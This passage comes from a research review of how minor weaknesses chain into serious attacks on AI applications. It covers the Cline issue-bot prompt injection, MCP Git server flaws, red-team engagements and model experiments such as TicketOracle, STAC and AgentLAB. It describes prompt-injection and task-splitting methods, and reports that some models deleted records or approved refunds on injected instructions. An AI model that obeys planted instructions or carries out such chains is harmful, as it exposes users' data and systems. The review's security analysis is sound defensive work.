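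| Flaw | What it allowed | GitHub's score (CVSS 4) | NVD's score (CVSS 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on where the server could create a repository | Turning any folder the server could reach into a repository | 6.5 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
| No check that a request stayed inside the permitted repository | Working on other repositories on the machine | 6.4 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Options passed to Git unchecked | Overwriting files | 6.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |

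GitHub, which issued the official records, rated all three flaws medium, while NVD rated each of them high or critical. The gap comes partly from where each organization counted the harm. GitHub used version 4 of CVSS and assigned all the harm to systems beyond the Git server, which that version weights less than harm to the server itself. NVD used the older version and counted the same harm against the server.

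NVD also scored the three flaws inconsistently. Its analysts assumed that a user must act before an attacker can exploit the first and third flaws, but not the second, although the attacker reaches all three through text that the model reads. Under the same assumption, the second flaw would score 8.1 and no longer be rated critical.

By themselves, the flaws let an attacker delete files or bring private files into the model's prompt, but not send them anywhere. Cyata then combined the flaws with a tool that can write files, either Anthropic's own file server or the one built into an editor. An old Git feature runs commands named in a repository's settings, so the attacker could turn a folder into a repository and have the model write settings that made Git run a command. Together, two useful features and one missing check let the attacker control a program on the victim's machine.

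Cyata's statement that the flaws "work on any configuration out of the box" is true of reading and deleting files, but running code required the second tool. Cyata says most setups had such a tool at the time, and that vendors have since restricted some of these routes. None of the three official descriptions mentions a file-writing tool, but GitHub's vector for the first flaw allows for serious harm of every kind, so its analysts may have considered something like this combination.

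Anthropic's handling of the report may reveal more than the scores. Cyata first reported the missing checks on 24 June 2025. The next day the report was marked "informative", meaning Anthropic had not accepted it. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report showing that an attacker could run code, and Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it in September. The same missing checks were now treated as worth fixing, although the comparison is imperfect because the second report also included the newly found third flaw.

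The maintainers made the repairs in the Git server, removing its tool for creating repositories and adding the missing checks to its other tools. Cyata advises users to review which MCP servers they run together, and that advice still applies after the update.

### The Cline incident

Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations, is the case in which someone working outside the usual rules of security research used the access gained through the chain. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a bot to their public GitHub project. The bot used Claude to read and answer new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account could post.

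In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed how a stranger could reach Cline's official releases by opening an issue. Cline's issue-sorting bot put each issue's title directly into its model's prompt, which allowed prompt injection. The bot could also run commands, a much broader power than sorting issues requires. GitHub lets a project's automatic jobs share a cache of files so they don't have to download everything again. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from that cache and held the credentials for publishing new versions.

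The bot had narrow permissions. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. According to Khan, the only secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude. But a shared cache connected the bot to a job with far more power, so a reviewer who looked only at the bot might have wrongly decided that Cline had contained it reasonably well.

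Two outside companies' choices made matters worse. In November 2025 GitHub changed how it clears old files from the cache, which let an attacker replace them much faster. The marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension tie credentials to the publisher, so the credentials for the test version could also publish the main one. Neither choice was a flaw in Cline, and a severity score for Cline's bot could have become outdated without any change to Cline's code.

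Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and sent several later messages, but got no useful reply. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But Cline's staff deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry through which it distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of the tool.

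That version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. The version stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites the security firm StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads and Microsoft's observation of a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. A researcher at another firm, Endor Labs, considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

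The attacker probably used the chain Khan had found. Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* recovering a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. Somebody had posted the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, and its title was modelled on tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project. But SafeDep cautions in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker obtained the credential.

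The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident's severity as "low", but Bargury objects that "this is as high as it gets". The advisory rates one unauthorised release that did little harm, whereas Bargury is rating what the attacker could have put in it. Bargury's rating is more useful for someone deciding how urgently to fix a similar pipeline. The advisory lists no CVE number or type of weakness, and it covers only the release, not the chain that probably led to it.

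Khan writes that the "individual components of this attack are not new". Attackers had poisoned build caches and stolen credentials before, but they usually had to get their code into the project or take over a maintainer's account first. With the AI component, they only had to post an issue. Whether this is a chain of minor weaknesses is debatable, because many analysts would consider letting strangers steer a program that runs commands a serious weakness, even if the program has few permissions.

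Cline stopped its release jobs from using the cache and switched npm publishing to a method that does not need a stored credential. Khan had also recommended removing the bot's ability to run commands and publishing test versions under a separate identity.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a chain in OpenAI's Codex project that resembles Cline's and began with a bot for labelling issues.

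### Whether a combination of permitted features is a vulnerability

The earlier Anthropic and Cline cases each involved a flaw that could be repaired, either a missing check or a cache shared by jobs that should have been separate. A dispute in February 2026 concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, which are packages that add tools to Anthropic's desktop application. Every part of the product worked as documented. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* argues that the application can take text from a low-risk source, such as a calendar, and act on it with a tool that runs programs on the user's machine. LayerX, which sells browser security, gave this behavior a CVSS score of 10, but Anthropic decided not to change it.

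LayerX's main argument is that, although a user may have good reasons to install each tool, there is no legitimate reason for calendar text to reach a program runner unless the user has knowingly agreed to it at least once. The extensions run with the user's full permissions and without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access. LayerX researcher Roy Paz told CSO Online, in *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), that assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity asked for permission before going beyond what the user had requested.

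Anthropic replied that the finding "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The user has to install the tools deliberately and allow them to run without permission prompts. Anthropic compares this to installing any third-party software, and says the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls set the security boundary. It accepts that prompt injection affects all language models and says it is working on the problem.

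The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what the user consented to. Anthropic holds that a user who lets a program runner work without asking for approval has permitted whatever the assistant later does with it. LayerX would say that the user agreed to run programs for their own purposes, not for those of whoever wrote a calendar entry. Anthropic's comparison with ordinary software is fair for the installation but fits the later behaviour less well, because an ordinary program runner does not follow instructions written in a calendar entry.

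Outside experts also disagreed about who was responsible. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that agents exist to chain actions together, so "that's the architecture, not a bug". He wanted customers to control which extensions they deploy and Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the lack of a common standard governing what an AI tool may do. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, was more critical of Anthropic. He said it could hardly argue that agents simply work this way when it had already built a sandbox for Claude Code.

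Even if LayerX is right that this is a vulnerability, the score of 10 is hard to accept. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned it himself. CVSS gives a 10 only when the victim need not do anything, but here the user must ask the assistant to act on the calendar. Microsoft was similarly generous in assuming no user action when it scored EchoLeak. The score also applies only to people who have installed both kinds of tool and turned off the prompts, presumably a minority of Claude's users. For them, the harm could be as bad as LayerX says.

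Both companies can therefore be partly right, because the combination is dangerous for some users but Anthropic has no single broken part to patch. Paz expects a fix to require a full redesign. In the meantime, only the organisation that chose the tools knows which of them run together, so it has to assess the combination whether or not there is a CVE number. Anthropic could make that easier by asking users for approval before text from one tool triggers another, since customers cannot add that safeguard themselves.

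### How far to trust the disclosed cases

The cases in workplace assistants and coding tools prove that such chains exist in widely used products. That conclusion doesn't depend on the motives of the people who found the flaws, because vendors repaired most of them and Cline published its own account of what went wrong. But the cases are a poor basis for estimating how often minor flaws can be joined or how much harm the average chain would do.

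The main problem is that researchers publish successes, and someone who spends a month trying and failing to connect three small flaws has nothing to announce. Marzouk's finding that every editor tested was vulnerable is more informative than most because it covers products that might have resisted. Paz's comparison with rival assistants is useful for the same reason, but a few trials by a company with a finding to promote are weak evidence that those assistants are safe.

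Many of the people who found these chains, like those who found the workplace chains, also have something to sell. Cyata, for example, ends its report on the Git server by presenting its own product as a way to control AI agents. This probably affects which cases they choose and how they describe them more than whether the attacks work. Exceptions include Rehberger, who works independently, and Marzouk, whom Resilient Cyber describes as a Microsoft employee, although IDEsaster included findings against GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product.

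Scores need the most caution, because the researchers who find a chain often propose its score and benefit from a high one. LayerX's 10 is the clearest example, and ForcedLeak's 9.4 isn't supported by a vector from the vendor. Vendors benefit from low scores, and they also decide which reports to accept and record. Cyata's first report almost didn't get a CVE number, and Cline ignored Khan's report for more than five weeks. Other researchers may well have given up at that point, leaving their chains out of the public record.

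## What red teams and penetration testers report

Commissioned tests avoid part of this selection problem, because the client pays whether or not the testers find anything interesting. In a penetration test, specialists search one of the client's systems for weaknesses within an agreed time. In a red-team exercise, they pursue a goal, such as control of an administrator's account, by whatever route works. Both kinds of tester see a whole system instead of one vendor's part of it, and they record weaknesses that did not lead to a successful attack. Sullivan (2025), in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?*, defends reporting minor findings, which some clients question.

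Most red team and penetration test reports stay confidential. The public usually learns of a test only when the testing company decides to write about it, so the published accounts are mostly of successes.

### The Quarkslab engagement

In June 2026 the French security firm Quarkslab described a red-team exercise against a client's live application, which included a chatbot. The testers started with a low-privileged account and gained control of the whole platform. To protect the client, Quarkslab demonstrated the flaws on a replica, an invented medical assistant. The replica used a different model because the original was no longer available, so the demonstration shows how the flaws connect but not how reliably the attack worked on the original model.

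The chain began with a cross-site scripting flaw in how the application displayed the model's answers. The testers got the model to include a script in its answer. Alone, this flaw was almost useless because the script ran only in the testers' own conversation. But the application never checked who owned a conversation, so another logged-in user could open a link to it and run the script too. The script could then copy the session cookie that the application used to recognize that user as logged in, so the takeover only required an administrator to click the link once.

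Quarkslab gives no severity ratings but calls the weaknesses individually "modest". The ratings below are estimates of how an analyst might have scored each one alone.

| Weakness | What it contributed | Rated alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the number of prompts | Let the testers probe the model quickly | Low |
| Outside images in the model's answers | Could leak a user's data, but played no part in the final chain | Medium |
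| Model's answers displayed without filtering | Ran a script in the attacker's own conversation | Low |
| Weak content security policy | Failed to block the script | Low |
| Session cookie readable by scripts | Let the script copy a user's login | Low |
| No ownership check on conversations | Exposed other users to the script | Medium |

The missing ownership check is the hardest to rate. A flaw that lets any logged-in user read other people's records, but not change them, typically scores 6.5 under CVSS 3.1, though a hospital might reasonably treat it as more urgent. The whole chain would probably score high or critical, because someone with a basic account can gain an administrator's powers with only one click from the victim.

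The model contributed less here than in EchoLeak or SearchLeak. It only repeated the attacker's text in a place where the application trusted it. It didn't look up private data for the final attack, and the attacker's privileges came from the administrator's login. An ordinary comment box without AI could have allowed the same attack if it had the same display flaw.

Quarkslab's main advice was to treat the model as untrusted and to check and encode all its output. It also recommended a stricter content security policy and proper access checks on conversations. Putting output handling first makes sense because an administrator may have good reason to read other people's conversations, so an ownership check might not have protected the most important account, the administrator's.

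Public disclosures describe similar flaws in other chatbots, including the Lenovo support chatbot covered in OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists four weaknesses that the firm Pen Test Partners found in the train operator's chatbot, including conversation numbers that the server did not verify properly and a script that ran only in the user's own chat. Eurostar had not commissioned the work, and the testers did not try to reach anyone else's conversations. The blog post *Eurostar chatbot analysis* objects that they therefore showed no chain with real impact. That is accurate, but they could not properly have gone further without Eurostar's permission.

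### Where the model came in the attack

In several tests, the model had nothing to do with the most serious result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In one of its five case studies, an application processed videos with an outdated media component, which let an attacker use a malicious video file for server-side request forgery. The flaw would have existed in a video service without any AI. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

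*Top AI security vulnerabilities in 2026 and how to mitigate them* (The Missing Link, 2026) describes a client's application that handled prompt injection well, but its API did not authenticate callers, so an outsider could retrieve any user's personal information. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Google's security firm Mandiant tested before launch. An exposed interface allowed SQL injection, which gave the testers remote control of the database server.

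Component scores work well enough for flaws like these, because any analyst would rate remote control of a bank's database server as serious whether or not the server sits behind a chatbot.

They work less well when an attack passes through the model from one weakness to the next. In a second test by The Missing Link, weak access controls let the testers write into other users' chat sessions. The application cleaned users' input correctly, so a script typed in directly would have failed. So the testers used prompt injection to make the model write the script, which then ran. A reviewer could have checked the input filter, found that it worked, and missed the problem.

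The German firm cirosec found a content security policy that allowed images from an attacker's domain. Its testers got the model to write image addresses containing customers' email addresses, which the browser sent to that domain when it requested the images. In *Penetration Testing LLM Web Apps* (2026), cirosec notes that a loose or missing policy is "usually rated as uncritical". This is the usual rating for the flaw, whereas the estimates for EchoLeak and ForcedLeak depend on hindsight.

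Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that used two prompt injections. The first revealed which internal functions the application had, and the second got the model to write a script that used them. Running the script exposed private user data. This operation is better support than the video case for their lesson that language models "amplify existing security risks", although they give few details and don't say how serious each step looked alone.

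Sometimes the model itself makes the harmful decision. A banking chatbot tested by Mandiant accepted the chat history sent back from the user's side without checking it. The testers inserted false system messages, and the model then let them make unauthorised changes to accounts. Researchers at the ACTION AI Institute found that eight of 20 chatbot plugins for websites also failed to verify the chat history. More than 1,500 sites used those eight plugins.

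In a case from Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and a retailer's AI agent approved the refund instead of sending it for manual review. Kroll describes no legacy weakness in this attack, and it hardly involved a chain, because the retailer had authorized the model to pay out money based on an image the customer supplied.

In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI red team, which has assessed dozens of applications, reported its three most significant findings: running code written by the model, setting poor permissions on the documents the model could retrieve, and displaying answers with links or images that could leak data. All three concern the application around the model. NVIDIA writes that letting too many people add material to the document store is "often an early element of an attack chain", but gives no count. It also warns that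 this weakness is hard to remove because it often comes with a feature people want, such as summaries of incoming email.

Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the testing firm NCC Group, reported similarly mixed results from client tests, including exposed administrator passwords and code running inside a company's cloud systems. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, argues that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input, which is close to the rule David C prefers. Brauchler suggests reviewers imagine replacing each model with an attacker and work out what that attacker could do. The review would then cover permitted features as well as flaws.

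### What the totals count

None of these teams reports how often an attack's outcome depended on an ordinary application flaw. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, comes closest. In its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), SQL injection was the most common finding in tests of AI applications during 2024, at 19.4% of the total. Unsafe handling of the model's output made up 14.5%, prompt injection 11.5% and stored cross-site scripting 9.7%. Cobalt concludes that attacks delivered by prompt injection often succeed because of traditional weaknesses. That may well be right, but Cobalt counted each finding separately, so its figures can't show how many of the SQL injection flaws an attacker could reach through a model.

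Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, based on data from 2026, reports a prompt injection frequency of 37.6%. The increase could mean that applications have changed, that testers now look harder for prompt injection, or that Cobalt counted differently. Cobalt also reports a severity figure of 34.4% for prompt injection, which appears to be the share of those findings rated high or critical. If so, testers rated about two-thirds of them medium or lower. They evidently don't treat susceptibility to prompt injection as serious in every application, although a strict reading of David C's argument would suggest they should. Kroll, which completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025, likewise writes that chaining raises prompt injection "from lower to a potentially serious risk".

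Several firms report that AI applications do badly in security tests. Cobalt rates 32% of its findings in AI systems as high or critical, compared with about 12% in conventional software. CyberCX (2026) found at least one severe problem in half of its tests of AI applications, almost double the rate for web applications. BreachLock reports prompt injection in 28% of the AI applications it tested. These figures are shares of findings, tests and applications, so they cannot be combined into one rate. They also cover only organisations that chose to pay for a test, and those organisations may be more careful than average or may already suspect a problem.

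Teams also count different kinds of work as operations. Four of Microsoft's five case studies concern what a model might generate, such as gender stereotypes or help with a scam, so its count of 100 products is not a count of searches for security flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed the practice and found significant uncertainty about what AI red-teaming covers and how it relates to red-teaming in conventional security.

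### Whether testers rate the chain or its parts

The published accounts of individual AI tests do not give severity scores for a chain of weaknesses or for each weakness in it. The clients' confidential reports may contain both. Quarkslab, cirosec and Kroll use the words "modest", "uncritical" and "lower" for the individual weaknesses, which suggests that testers would rate them well below the chain. However, these are general remarks by companies that sell such tests.

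Testers of ordinary web applications sometimes give a chain of flaws its own severity rating. A tester at LevelBlue combined several low-severity findings to reset the passwords of 20 accounts, which exposed payment card and banking details. The tester rated the combination critical because the attack was easy and the data sensitive. Software Secured's *The Domino Effect* describes medium- and low-severity flaws that together let an attacker cross from one customer's area of an application into another's. The firm gave the combined attack a CVSS score of 9.5.

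Testers were asking for a way to score combined weaknesses long before chatbots. *CVSS for Penetration Test Results (Part II)* (2012) criticizes the CVSS guidance of the time for telling analysts to ignore interactions between vulnerabilities. Its example is a network that uses Telnet, an old login protocol that sends passwords unencrypted, and that also lets an attacker redirect local traffic. Together, the two weaknesses expose everyone's passwords. CVSS now lets testers score vulnerabilities as a chain, but doesn't require it.

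A client may never learn of the combined risk if the tester misses it. AWS's *Severity ratings and CVSS metrics* explains that Amazon's automated testing service gives each finding its own severity rating. In a list like that, Quarkslab's client would have seen a handful of low and medium entries unless someone had added the takeover as a separate finding. Clients are slow to fix even serious problems. In Cobalt's 2026 data, they had resolved only 38.4% of high-risk AI findings. They probably take longer to fix minor ones, and Quarkslab's client could easily have postponed fixing a display flaw rated low, even though Quarkslab advised fixing it first.

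## What controlled experiments have measured

A penetration test can show that a chain works against one client's system, but testers rarely report how often it would work again or whether it would work with a different model. Researchers who build their own target can measure both. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran the experiment most directly relevant to chains, changing only the model inside one flawed application.

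### One flaw and seven models

The application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies and returns the contents. The same server runs an administration service that holds user records and can create or delete users and events. The service accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so outsiders can't reach it, but the assistant can because its fetching tool runs on that machine.

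The researchers deliberately created a server-side request forgery flaw by leaving out every check on the address the model passes to the tool. The attacker in their experiment has no login and can only chat with the assistant or post text about an event. They guess the address of an administration page from common naming conventions, and the attack works if the model passes that address to the tool.

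Four of the attacks went directly through the chat:

- In port probing, the attacker learned whether a particular service was running on the server.
- In the data leak, the attacker obtained users' personal details.
- In the unauthorised change, the attacker deleted a user or an event.
- The blind change had the same kind of effect, but the page returned nothing for the model to report.

In the indirect attack, the attacker put instructions in a concert review, and the model read them when somebody else asked about that concert.

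The researchers ran each attack ten times on each model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made the request and repeated the result in its answer. For the blind change, they checked a server log instead. They then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's standing instructions, with an order to refuse all others. Every direct attack failed on every model under these restrictions, so the table gives only the indirect results for that version.

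| Successes out of ten | Port probing | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind change | Indirect | Indirect, with written restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
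| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flaw was identical in every row, but the success rate depended on the model. All 40 direct attempts worked with Llama, and none worked with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. No one could have predicted these results from the application's code alone.

The models in the middle of the table had mixed results. GPT-oss never gave away user records in the direct data-leak attack but made the unauthorised change every time, so a team that ran only the data-leak test would have passed it. Gemini refused to probe ports but deleted records on request. Only three of the seven models carried out the direct attacks reliably, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that most did.

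Their definition of success may also exclude some harm. If a model deleted a user but didn't mention it in its answer, the trial counted as a failure.

Llama's result matters most for anyone who relies on written restrictions. A planted review that contradicted the list of permitted addresses got the model to fetch a forbidden one in all ten trials. The list was only text in the prompt, and the model still had to apply it, so the researchers can't be quite right that the direct attacks failed because the list catches a bad address before the model can reason about it. They recommend that the application build each address itself from a checked event number, so that the model never supplies one. This ought to work with any model, but they did not test it.

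### How much ten trials can show

The ten trials for each model and attack took place in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals in the port-probing attack began as long explanations and shrank almost to single words, which suggests that the later trials partly repeated the earlier ones. Ten successes or failures in one conversation may therefore provide little more evidence than one or two independent results.

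Ten trials would be few even if they were independent. An attack that worked 26% of the time would still fail all ten in about one experiment in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so a score of 0/10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (one-sided 95% bound). Much lower rates can matter too, because an attacker can often try again. At a true rate of 5%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

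The contrast between the extremes holds despite these objections. Llama complied in all four direct conversations and Claude in none, which is unlikely to be chance even if each conversation counts only once. The difference between 7/10 and 10/10 is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

Llama's rise from 6/10 to 10/10 on the indirect attack could have come from the written restrictions, a change to the planted review, or chance. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the restrictions "amplified" the attack, but they had also added text to the review meant to defeat the restrictions.

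The researchers did not refine their prompts to beat particular models, since they wanted to study the application, not invent new attacks. The zero success rates for Claude and GPT-5.2 therefore measure resistance to one set of prompts, and a persistent attacker might do better. The results also cover only one application and one class of flaw, so they don't include success rates for other flaws, such as cross-site scripting or a missing access check.

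### The SQL experiments of 2023

Three years earlier, results varied much less between models. For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listings site with a chatbot that turned questions into database queries. One version of the chatbot could run only a single query per question, and the other could run several. They wrote seven attacks and ran each 30 times with GPT-3.5. Each attack succeeded every time on any version that could run it, with one exception. An attack that falsified the chatbot's answers worked in only 60% of attempts on the multi-query version.

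Three of the seven attacks needed no trickery because the model had no instructions to refuse. The researchers then added written rules against changing data or reading other users' records, which stopped the simplest attempts but not more elaborate ones. In the most serious indirect attack, text stored in a job listing caused the chatbot to replace a user's email address when someone else asked an innocent question about jobs.

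Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models. Two were too unreliable to run the multi-query chatbot. On the five capable models, including GPT-3.5, every attack worked except the email replacement, which they could not reproduce on GPT-4 and only partly completed on two others. They reported whether each attack was possible, not how often it worked.

The results were uniform in 2023 but varied in 2026, perhaps because newer models resist attacks better. The difference could also come from the prompts. Pedro and colleagues rewrote most of theirs to suit each model, while the TicketOracle prompts were not tailored this way. The two experiments can't separate these effects.

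There is some direct evidence that models have improved. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success when they tried techniques similar to those from 2023 on the newer models in their set. A plain order to disregard earlier instructions, once the best-known form of prompt injection, no longer worked reliably. Such an order didn't always work in 2023 either. GPT-3.5 refused one to delete a table once the written rules were in place, though the attackers succeeded with a more elaborate prompt. The TicketOracle attacks also used more than a plain order.

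The older study also tested defences. Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing open-source shop application, reproduced all seven attacks on it, and then changed the software around the model. A database account without permission to alter data stopped four attacks. A program that rewrote every query to cover only the current user's records stopped two more and added less than two milliseconds per query.

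Those two defences worked whatever the model wrote, which supports the view that the model mostly gives attackers a way to reach older flaws. The remaining attack, which falsified the chatbot's answers, broke no database rule. Only a second model that screened the query results stopped it, and the researchers warn that an attacker could fool that model too. They tested the defences only with the original attacks, which were not designed to get round them.

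### LLMSmith and flaws that were already critical

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024) examined software written by other people, whereas the SQL study used applications its researchers had set up themselves. Liu, Deng and colleagues built a tool, LLMSmith, to search 11 frameworks (packages of ready-made code for building applications around a model) for ways a user's request could lead the application to run code. They found 20 flaws, 19 that let an attacker run code and one that let an attacker read and write files.

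The researchers then attacked 51 applications that might contain such flaws and compromised 17 of them, 16 by running code and one through SQL injection. This success rate of one third cannot be generalized to all AI applications, because the researchers had searched for ones likely to be vulnerable. Thirteen of the 34 failed attacks were on applications that did not work properly, so those failures are not evidence that the applications were secure.

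The researchers succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they could read (58.3%) and only three of the 27 others (11.1%). They attribute the gap to source code making an attacker's work easier. That is probably part of the reason, but they had also picked the 24 because they used a vulnerable function, while nine of the other 27 turned out to be unable to run code.

LLMSmith is weak evidence that minor flaws add up to a serious attack. Ten of the 20 flaws had severity scores when the study appeared, nine of them 9.8 and the other 8.4, so an analyst looking at any one of these alone would already have called it critical or nearly so. The study is still sometimes relevant to arguments about chains because a request in plain language led to control of a server.

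The closest thing to a chain of unequal weaknesses occurred in two of the compromised applications, where Liu and colleagues used a badly set file permission to move from an ordinary account to full control of the server. (Two other applications gave them full control at once because they were already running with the highest privileges.) A loose permission on a server that outsiders can't log in to might well have received a low rating, but here it only worsened a breach that was already critical.

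### Sequences of harmless-looking steps

More recent experiments come closer to testing how minor weaknesses combine into a serious attack, though the parts they combine are mostly permitted actions, not flaws. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) generated 483 sequences of two to six tool calls in which only the last call did harm. The study tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) built on eight different models. The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for all but one of the agents.

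The researchers also tried the last request alone on 390 of the cases. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. Most of the attacks therefore did not need the earlier steps, which added about 22 percentage points to the success rate. Part of that gain may come from repeated tries, because the full sequence allowed up to three at the last step and the comparison allowed one.

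The agents did not carry out the whole sequence either, because Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation history, which an attacker could do only in some systems. The attacker also had direct access to the assistant and usually knew what data and tools it had. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover the data, the success rate on GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%. Without a prepared sequence it was 12.5%, so the sequence made a larger relative difference in this more realistic setting. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and the researchers list checks by people and other models as future work.

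*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on the same six models, which offers a check on the main result from TicketOracle. In its tool-chaining attacks, a malicious user asks for a series of actions that each seem harmless. In task injection, the attacker plants instructions, spread over several steps, in material the agent reads.

| Model | Tool chaining | Task injection |
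|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The choice of model mattered almost as much for planted instructions as it did in TicketOracle. It mattered far less for tool chaining, which worked at least 73% of the time on every model. A company that picks a model for its resistance to prompt injection may therefore gain little protection against a user who splits a harmful task into ordinary requests. However, the tool-chaining results do not show an outsider gaining access. If the user already has permission for every action, the model contributes only by failing to refuse.

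The same study gives another reason to distrust a zero success rate from a simple test. A single planted message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in about 2% of cases, but an attack spread over several steps succeeded in 21.5%. Neither succeeded against Claude.

In software development, harmless-looking steps can together create a new flaw. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) wrote 199 sets of three routine-looking programming tasks. They ran an attack to check that the software became exploitable only after all three tasks. Nine coding agents produced exploitable software in 53% to 86% of the sets. When the researchers asked four of those agents for the whole change at once, the rate was between 0% and 20.4%, because the Claude models mostly refused and the OpenAI models mostly wrote a safer version.

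Review did not reliably catch the exploitable changes. AI reviewers approved about a quarter of them under ordinary instructions, and an ordinary code scanner raised a security warning on only 87 of the 199. Reviewers told to think like penetration testers missed between 3.0% and 17.6%.

One possible explanation is that an agent handling each task separately cannot detect their combined purpose. Steinberg and Gal tested this by giving the agents a memory of all three tasks, and report that this closed only about half of the gap between the split and direct requests. Their detailed figures suggest a smaller effect. The largest drop they report, for GPT-5.3, was 22.6 percentage points, roughly a third of that model's gap.

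The agents write the flaws in these chains during the attack, so the chains don't join legacy weaknesses. The attacker must also be able to assign work to a company's coding agent. The researchers kept about half of some 400 candidate chains, so the rates apply to attacks selected to work, not to ordinary programming tasks.

### Skills that are safe only when separate

An agent can also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) compared skills running alone with the same skills running together. They counted a success only if something in the test system changed, not if the model merely described a harmful action.

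One set of tests paired a skill that finds things with a skill that acts on them. The attack success rate was near zero with either skill alone and 33.6% with both. In another set, a security-checking skill gave a favourable report before a harmful skill was installed, and the attack succeeded over 96.5% of the time on four of five models. In the last set, background advice from one skill raised the agent's approval rate for risky requests from 15.7% to 27.0%.

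This design comes closest so far to directly testing whether parts do more harm together than separately. The near-zero starting point is partly a result of the design, because a skill that can only look for files cannot alter them. The approval test is more informative in this respect, because the agent could approve a risky request with or without the advice. With the advice, risky approvals rose by about 11 points.

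*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) estimates how common such combinations are. The researchers ran an automatic check on all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Each skill had already passed inspection. The check flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After people reviewed a sample with help from language models, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of the hits were real risks, so a tool that flags every suspicious combination will mostly raise false alarms. That still leaves about 14,000 real risks in one registry, and an inspector looking at one skill at a time could not find any of them.

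In a further test, the request stayed the same and only the installed skills changed. The models complied most often when they had no skills. Installing more skills gave a model more ways to do harm but did not make it more willing. Similarly, the TicketOracle server offered every model the same opening, and only some used it. A model without skills may also agree to a harmful request but have no means to carry it out.

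### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the same legacy flaws with and without an AI component. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried different models but always included one. Pedro and colleagues repaired the software around a chatbot but did not test the site without the chatbot. Xie and colleagues tested the parts separately, but an AI agent ran them in every condition, and they were skills rather than known flaws with severity ratings.

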